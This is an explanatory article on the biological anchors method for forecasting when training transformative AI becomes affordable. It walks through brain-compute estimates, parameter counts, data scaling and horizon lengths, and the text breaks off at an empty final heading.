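# The biological anchors method for forecasting transformative AI, and its use for bounding dates rather than pinpointing them

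## What does the biological anchors report try to forecast?

The biological anchors method estimates when it will become affordable to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. Nobody knows how much computation such a system would take, so the method infers a range of figures from biology, chiefly from the processing rate of the human brain and the history of evolution. Cotra (2020) set out the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* while a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes.

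The report is a four-part draft dated July 2020. It grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Cotra says that the project broadened considerably after those discussions and that the conclusions are her own. She called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When she opened it to comments in September 2020, in a forum post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share key graphics without the rest of the report. The report is over 200 pages long with its appendices, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Open Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it had changed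 its name to Coefficient Giving.

### Training, running and counting operations

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them to useful ones. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, gives the example of a network that has to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Its developers feed in a million labelled images, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the right answer becomes more likely on similar images. The developers don't have to specify what a cat looks like, but training this way takes a great deal of calculation because every example requires another pass through the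 network.

Running a model takes much less computation than training it. The parameters stay fixed, and the network turns an input into an output in one sweep of arithmetic, called a "forward pass". Cotra notes that in the simplest kind of network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per pass. A simple network of GPT-2's size would therefore need roughly 3 billion operations per pass.

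The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count measures the size of a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to do that much computation. A hundred of these machines, sharing the work perfectly, would need about twelve days.

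Researchers call computation "compute" when they treat it as a resource to buy, and they compare amounts of it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said that her estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative system span about 22 orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, doubling or halving one input matters very little.

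### Transformative AI and the transformative model

The term "transformative AI" predates the report. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), then running Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would be transformative if it met any one of three conditions: it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition; it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, at about the cost of employing people; or it was central to a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drove the transition.

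This definition concerns the effects of AI systems, not whether they are conscious or can do everything a person can. It therefore differs from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the more common term, which refers to a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still be transformative if it were good enough at, say, scientific research.

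Cotra bases her definition of transformative AI on how much economic growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution. On her rough figures, gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. She defines transformative AI as software that would speed up growth tenfold again if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and she told Filan that transformative AI would shorten this to two and a half years. An AI industry could earn enormous sums and change many professions without coming anywhere near that threshold.

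Defining transformative AI by its effects doesn't specify what anyone would have to build. Cotra therefore works with a narrower concept, the "transformative model", which is a single trained model whose many running copies would together have the required impact. In the interview with Filan, she described it as something like GPT-3, but with general enough abilities and wide enough use to set off the transition. A concrete example is a virtual worker that can do remotely what a human worker can do, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. Cotra thinks such a worker would be sufficient for transformative AI but somewhat more than necessary, since actual transformative AI could be superhuman at some tasks, poor at others, and a little less capable overall.

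The virtual worker is also the reason the report draws on biology. If a system with roughly human abilities would be transformative, then the human brain is a working example of such a system, and its processing rate gives a first guess at how large the model has to be.

### Why the forecast concerns affordability

Cotra asks, as quoted by Epoch AI, in which year the computation required to train a transformative model might "become attainable for an AI development project". This is the year somebody could first pay for the training run. Transformative AI might not arrive then, because projects might not attempt the run, or might fail.

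One reason for asking about compute is that it comes in standard units and has a price history, whereas there is no agreed unit for ideas or for the usefulness of data. The more important reason is a belief that compute has been the scarcest ingredient in AI progress. Epoch AI point out that many of the algorithms behind recent successes are decades old and became competitive only once researchers could run them on far more hardware. They also note that compute had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown by a factor of 44 since 2012. However, the figure of 44 comes from image recognition alone, and the fact that developers bought much more compute does not by itself show that compute was responsible for the progress.

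Transformative AI could arrive before or after developers can afford the compute to train it. Cotra told Filan that it might come sooner if developers combine hand-written programs with a collection of specialised models, none of which would count as transformative alone. It might come later if they can afford the compute but lack suitable data or training environments. She guessed that such factors outside the calculation add considerable uncertainty, but less than the calculation already contains.

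Epoch AI also treats the year in which training one giant model becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive, because training such a model is an unusually brute-force way to build it. Cheaper methods could bring transformative AI sooner, although unforeseen obstacles could still delay it.

### The decision behind the report

Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast because it had money to allocate. It probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this view moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would not bring the figure below 1%. He wrote that he would not have given the risks of AI such high priority without this belief. He also acknowledged that it rested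 on many undocumented conversations, so he could not hope to be very convincing in print. Open Philanthropy itself called the view "very contentious" in a later note, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*.

The 10% estimate from 2016 covered the 20 years to 2036, and the report's main practical purpose was to check whether it held up. Cotra told Filan that if there is a good case that transformative AI could arrive within 10 to 20 years, a funder should move money towards AI risk. It can also make quite specific bets, because there is a fair chance that today's institutions will build the system on today's architectures. If the plausible window had begun 40 years out, she said, Open Philanthropy would have leaned towards work that takes a generation to have an effect, such as programmes for high-school students. It would also have talked less about AI,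 since the researchers who mattered might be the children of the people it could talk to now.

The report's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. For a decision of this kind, the funder needs to know whether the probability of a fairly near date is above or below a threshold, and the most likely year hardly matters. Karnofsky later recommended a similar use of the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

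### What earlier forecasts left out

Decades before Cotra, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power. In this approach, the forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, then extends the long fall in the price of computing power to find the year when a machine as fast as the brain becomes cheap. The forecaster expects human-level AI at about that time. Cotra told Filan that "cheap" might mean $1,000 or $10,000, and that such forecasts tended to put AGI somewhere between 2010 and 2030.

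A computer fast enough to run the brain's software would still need that software. In 2016, Karnofsky reviewed extrapolations of hardware progress and concluded that hardware to match the brain might already exist, but that this had very limited relevance to what AI systems could do.

Besides the cost of running a program like the brain, Cotra added an estimate of the cost of finding one, which in present-day AI means the cost of training. Training is far more expensive than running. Karnofsky estimated that, as of 2021, it would cost around a million trillion dollars to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes days to months of thinking. That is far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra told Filan that others may have briefly discussed the cost of training in public, but she considered hers the first thorough treatment.

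She also thought that it corrected a common habit of expecting AGI either very soon or very late, with little probability on the decades between. Some expected AGI any day because they thought brain-equivalent hardware was already cheap. Others thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could never get there, and named dates 70 years off. Including an explicit search cost gives a reason to consider those middle decades, because training could cost vastly more than running one brain-sized program and still become affordable in less than a lifetime.

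### The two halves of the calculation

The forecast has two parts. The first is the 2020 training requirement, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Cotra expresses this as a probability distribution combining several hypotheses, each of which ties the requirement to a different biological quantity. The second is a year-by-year projection of what developers can afford to train. It depends on how much the best-funded project will spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how much better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result.

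Write R for the 2020 requirement, A(Y) for the FLOP that the best-funded project could buy in year Y, and g(Y) for the factor by which algorithmic progress has cut the requirement by then. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in year Y is

P(Y) = Pr[ R ÷ g(Y) ≤ A(Y) ].

Suppose, for example, that in a certain year the leading project can buy 10²⁸ FLOP, and that algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since 2020. Its training run is then equivalent to one using 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If a fifth of the probability in the distribution for R lies at or below 10³⁰, there is a 20% chance that the project can afford to train the model that year. As budgets grow, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, this threshold rises, and the probability rises with it.

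Cotra devotes the first three parts of the report largely to R, the computation required to train a transformative model, and projects affordability in the fourth. She can project affordability by extending past trends in prices and budgets, but because nobody had trained a transformative model, her estimate of R has to start from the brain.

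## How much computation does the brain perform, and how large a model does that suggest?

Cotra took her figure for the brain's processing rate from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report by a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. His best guess is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second. He thinks this would more likely than not be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

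He asks how much computation would be enough, which is easier to answer than how much is strictly necessary. He compares this to building a brick bridge when there is only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design could use. Similarly, studying the brain can show that a certain number of operations would be enough, even though a well-written program might need far fewer. The estimate also doesn't depend on the brain doing anything like floating-point arithmetic.

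### Four methods

Carlsmith gives most weight to the "mechanistic method," which counts the operations needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce the signals they send one another. With this method, he gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's "functional method" takes the computation a machine needs to approximate the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations per second, which implied about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and researchers are unsure what the better-studied parts of the visual cortex are doing.

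The "limit method" uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed for each operation that erases information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2016 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg used these two facts to calculate that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² such operations per second. Carlsmith doubts that the true requirement is above limits of this kind, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The bound is about seven orders of magnitude above his best guess, so it rules out only the most extreme estimates.

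Finally, the "communication method" compares signal traffic within the brain to signal traffic within computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate a range of roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith reports but did not vet.

Many earlier authors had also arrived at figures between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Most of them multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different methods. The estimate also depends heavily on how much biological detail a model has to include. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a simple network model and 10⁴³ FLOP/s with a simulation of individual molecules.

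### Counting synapses

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in total.

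Carlsmith assumes that a synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average. Many earlier estimates used averages of around 100, and some neurons can fire faster than that. But the brain's energy supply limits the average rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The remaining input is the number of operations per spike. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent that with one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure. This covers a 2010 estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for other complications. The two ends of the range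 are then

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Cotra gave Filan a shorter version, in which each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle.

Synapses also change in strength as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for this, which leaves the total in roughly the same range. He bases this partly on the training of artificial networks, where working out how to adjust the parameters takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Some biological changes are also too rare to require much computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks.

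Neurons also signal by releasing slow-acting chemicals that spread through the tissue, and cells called glia, long regarded mainly as support for neurons, can influence how neurons behave. Carlsmith accepts that some of these processes affect how well the brain performs, but he expects them to add little to the FLOP count because they are mostly slower, less precisely targeted or less frequent than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet of one of these chemicals.

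### Hidden computation inside neurons

A common objection is that counting synapses misses most of what goes on inside neurons. Cotra replied to Filan that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the activity inside a neuron would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing before it dominated the total.

Carlsmith's analysis shows a weakness in this reply. A synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, but a simulation may have to check every millisecond whether each neuron is about to fire. Those thousand checks per second would cancel out the savings from having a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Christiano suggested to him that a simulation could add up a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spikes at once, which would reduce the computation again.

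The amount of computation the neurons add therefore depends on how complicated a model of each one has to be. Carlsmith's figures for several candidate models are below, with the computation per neuron worked out from the size of each time-step.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
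| Izhikevich model, a cheap imitation of many known firing patterns | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical currents | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one neuron | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a decent default and thinks running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be overkill. Simpler models have had some success predicting when neurons fire, although many of the tests used cells in a dish.

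The last row comes from a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. If every neuron in the brain needed the larger network, the estimate for the whole brain would be about two million times Carlsmith's best guess.

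Carlsmith treats this as a real but limited sign of hidden complexity. The study was new and unpublished when he wrote, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might work as well. They were also trying to reproduce the neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, and the brain's abilities may not depend on that much precision. Something can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, may take a supercomputer to predict, but it can't do what the supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

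Amodei suggested a reason to expect a smaller correction. Much of the suspected extra computation would take place in the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear operation, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive through ten branches, each with its own non-linear operation, the total rises only to 1,120. Because branches merge on their way to the cell body, there can't be more of these operations than inputs, which caps the increase at about elevenfold. However, this calculation counts every input at every time-step. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives but every branch needs an update each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total by roughly 100 or 1,000 times.

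Neuroscience can't yet settle how much computation the brain performs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. According to Carlsmith, a shortage of FLOP/s doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is more evidence of ignorance than of hidden computation. He found that experts' answers often depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some assumed simple models were adequate until shown otherwise, while others assumed that the biological detail mattered. His own range is closer to the first view. That is reasonable, but there is a real possibility that the brain's requirement is several orders of magnitude higher.

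### From a brain to a transformative model

Cotra centres her estimate for a transformative model on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Developers can run the same model faster or slower, so this unit describes the model's size independently of hardware speed.

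The factor of ten is the net result of two adjustments that she explained to Filan. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, which might lower the estimate by one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, which she took to add a couple of orders of magnitude. Eyes, for example, fit more resolution into less space than cameras do and take less energy to make. Filan was surprised that intelligent designers could do worse than blind evolution, and she replied that a small fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had had billions of years.

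Her other example, solar panels, is more mixed, because they convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She acknowledged that the result of such a comparison depends on the metric. None of these metrics measures the number of operations needed for a mental task, so the examples support the direction of the adjustment better than its size. There is still good reason to make such an adjustment, because Carlsmith's figure assumes that suitable software already exists, whereas Cotra needs the size of a model that developers could produce with the methods of 2020. She expects the adjustment to shrink as designs improve.

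### The parameter count

The cost of training also depends on the number of parameters. Cotra estimates it from the amount of work that each parameter does per second. In typical networks, each one accounts for about 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass. She expects a transformative model running at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, for three reasons:

- Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second, and parameters are loosely analogous to synapses.
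- People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, so a model that handled one piece of text per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up.
- People react in about 250 milliseconds, or close to 100 if they are highly skilled, which corresponds to 4 to 10 actions per second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. The middle of the range, in orders of magnitude, is 10 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose a somewhat higher value of about 30, because models with fewer parameters need less training data and developers would try to economise. Her central estimate is therefore

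10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

That falls within the range for the number of synapses in the brain and is about 200,000 times the size of GPT-2. The ratio is an empirical regularity that designers can break. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, for example, each forward pass uses only a small fraction of the parameters, so the model can be very large and still need little computation to run.

### Size and ability

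Fast hardware isn't enough without the right software. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's best guess. Computers also need enough memory, and must move data quickly enough to keep their processors busy. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

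Cotra's allowance for training accounts for some of the difficulty of finding the software. Carlsmith illustrates how much computation training can take with ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

A sceptic can still argue that human reasoning is different in kind from the pattern recognition that networks learn, so a model of any size would need a fundamentally new approach to gain the missing abilities. Karnofsky thinks this may be right but wouldn't bet on it. He doubts that understanding is deeply distinct from very good pattern recognition, and notes that people's own reasoning often breaks down in unfamiliar situations. He adds that critics had not described "true reasoning" precisely enough to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. Even if breakthroughs are necessary, the forecast is too optimistic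 only if researchers fail to make them over several decades.

Karnofsky also compares AI models with animals. By the report's measure, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's. Guille Costa, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, looked for the most impressive things honeybees can do and concluded that AI systems could apparently do them too. This check is useful because a clear failure to match bees would have counted against the method, but it is loose because someone has to choose which abilities to compare, and matching an insect is little evidence about science or long-term planning.

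### How errors carry forward

Cotra estimates the FLOP needed for training with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful signal about its performance. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters.

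Because Cotra derives P from F, an error in the size of the brain enters the formula twice. If F is ten times too low, P is too, and the training requirement is too low by a factor of 10^(1+α). If data needs grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters, α would be 1, and an error of one order of magnitude would become two. With α between 0 and 1, the resulting error is smaller than that, but at least as large as the original. If the brain needed the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by the seven-layer network, the training requirement could rise by more than 12 orders of magnitude.

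Errors of one or two orders of magnitude matter less than the choice of horizon length, H. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. With model size held fixed, the choice of H moves her median training requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

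## How much training would a brain-sized neural network need?

Cotra's formula for the cost of training is easier to follow with its units written in:

training FLOP = F (FLOP per subjective second) × H (subjective seconds per data point) × K × P^α (data points)

F and P come from the estimate of the brain's processing rate. Cotra drew K and α from theory and from experiments on neural networks. She had very little evidence about H, the effective horizon length.

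### How much data a model needs

Larger models need more data because training has more parameters to set. With α = 0.8, Cotra's central value, doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as much data. The constant K scales the data requirement and also accounts for any repeated passes over the same data.

The evidence on α was mixed. Many results in learning theory imply a value of 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported results that correspond to 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. An earlier study of several kinds of task, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, pointed to 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan and colleagues because they measured how much data a model needs to reach a target accuracy, which her formula requires. The earlier study measured how much data it takes before a model can no longer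 fit all of it.

In a worked example, Cotra sets K at 1,700. Her central transformative model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so it would need

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points,

or about two per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so this model would be more than a thousand times larger than anything behind the trend. Over that distance, raising α by 0.1 would roughly double the data requirement, provided K still matched the models that already existed.

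### What counts as one data point

For a language model, a data point might be a single word. The model predicts the next word in a text and gets immediate feedback. A model learning the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before it gets a win or a loss. Cotra gave Filan two longer examples: a student might spend an hour on a hard maths problem before checking the answer, and an animal might live for years before it reproduces or fails to, which is the signal that natural selection acts on.

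H is the length of experience in each of these cases. Epoch AI define it more formally as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one hand, where feedback comes in under a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. H could differ between the two by up to eight orders of magnitude.

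Filan wondered whether H was just another name for noise in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but different. If a coin flip decides whether an image-recognition model gets feedback on an answer, the model will need more images, but a computer can process them in parallel because no answer depends on another. Making coffee, by contrast, requires walking to the kitchen, putting on the pot, waiting for it to boil and pouring, in that order, before there is anything to judge. The feedback may be clear, but running more examples in parallel doesn't make it arrive sooner. Developers can shorten the wait only by adding intermediate rewards, such as one for reaching the kitchen.

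Both problems add computation, so Filan asked why the distinction mattered for an estimate of total FLOP. Cotra answered that she trusted existing tasks as a guide to future noise but not to future horizons, because horizons were getting longer. In 2015, models learning Atari games took account of about the next seven seconds. By 2020, for models learning the competitive video games StarCraft and Dota 2, the horizon was minutes ahead. She expected more realistic tasks to lengthen horizons further.

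Long horizons also make training slow. If a training run involves 1,000 updates in sequence, and each update follows a subjective year of experience, the model would have to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in a calendar year. For a similar reason, Cotra expected a long-horizon model to need thousands of forward passes per second during training.

### What short horizons could achieve

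Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people were doing in 2020. Her main example was customer service. Developers could train a language model on text from the internet, fine-tune it on transcripts of calls, and then improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors. Most calls last a few minutes, and she expected H to be shorter than that, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. She also listed routine coding, scheduling, research assistance, and repetitive but dexterous factory work such as tying knots. All of this work breaks up into short, similar chunks for which developers can define good performance.

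Her case for long horizons starts from the speed of the transition. A model that sped up economic growth tenfold within a few years would constantly face situations its training data didn't cover, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training is far less efficient. DeepMind's StarCraft model AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals reach that level in a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

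Cotra doubted that researchers would soon hand-code an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a human. She thought they would more likely use ordinary training to find a model that learns well by its own methods, which is called "meta-learning". Evolution seems to have done something similar with animal brains over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes about a generation to tell which of two brains learns better, the horizon for meta-learning could also be months or years.

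She calls this a "naive" default, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Natural selection works only through survival and reproduction, but a developer can test how well a model learns after an hour. Cotra's own example does this. She estimates the cost of training a model to master unfamiliar video games as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size:

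10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

(Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of 3 × 10⁹, but her answer matches the smaller number.) That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which she gave as a reason nobody had done it. The absence of such a model is weak evidence, though, because there would also be none if meta-learning didn't work at that scale.

Cotra also describes several ways to shorten the horizon of a task that looks long:

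- Human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as adults praise a child for doing homework.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result.
- Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers of any length.
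- The long-term part of a task may be simple to learn. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's model played it well with a horizon of about two, because its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Real training would mix data points of different lengths, and a small share of long ones can largely determine the average. If 1% of them last a year, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a version in which horizons rise in tenfold steps from one second to a billion, and a fixed fraction of the remaining data goes to each step. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She began the project thinking that long-horizon training would use most of the compute and ended it very uncertain. She wrote that differing intuitions about this seemed to be an important reason why the people she had talked to disagreed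 about timelines.

### The three neural network anchors

Cotra couldn't settle on a value for H, so she split the range from one second to a billion seconds into three variants, each covering three orders of magnitude. One second is close to the shortest horizons in existing training, and a billion seconds is longer than people in the ancestral environment took to grow up and reproduce. Within each variant, she treated every order of magnitude as equally likely.

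At F = 10¹⁶ and P = 3 × 10¹⁴, a horizon of one second gives

10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

A year is about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year horizon raises the requirement to about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for each variant's median horizon, alongside the median Cotra reports.

| Variant | Range of H | Median H | Cotra's median FLOP | FLOP from central values |
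|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Multiplying the central values gives results 2 to 20 times higher than her medians. An exact match was unlikely because she combined probability distributions for the inputs, not single numbers. Her successive medians are about 3,000 times apart, although the successive median horizons are only 1,000 times apart. Epoch AI list slightly different medians of 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. Each of these discrepancies is roughly one order of magnitude, while her short and long variants differ by seven. She gives the medium variant the most weight.

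### More data for the same model

Two years after the draft, new evidence changed the estimate of α. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. The best results came from increasing both in equal proportion, which means α is 1.

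They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as models grow because extra parameters and extra data reduce a model's errors at about the same rate.

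Under this rule, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many as before. The compute needed for training rises by the same factor, to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP for a one-second horizon and 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP for a one-year horizon. A common shortcut for language models, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, gives about 10³¹ FLOP. This is lower than the one-second figure because Cotra's central model performs about 33 operations per parameter in each subjective second.

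Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar calculation in the comments on a forum post by the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. He wrote that if transformative models were 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would take ten times more compute to train than Cotra had estimated. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone relying on the neural network anchors. nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's distribution for α was broad and already gave substantial probability to values of 1 or more, so the Chinchilla result mattered less than it seemed. Her central values were also closer to the Chinchilla rule than common practice was. For a model of GPT-3's size, they imply 1.7 trillion data points, compared with 3.5 trillion under the Chinchilla rule and the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used.

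Chinchilla showed that developers could train models more efficiently, getting better performance from a smaller model with more data. This ought to bring real progress forward, but oddly it pushes the forecast back because, as nostalgebraist explained, the method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain and then estimates the cost of training a model that large. The forecast captures the benefit only if the forecaster also reduces F and P because a smaller network could now do the same work. Developers have since gone further and often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

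### Testing the effect of horizon length

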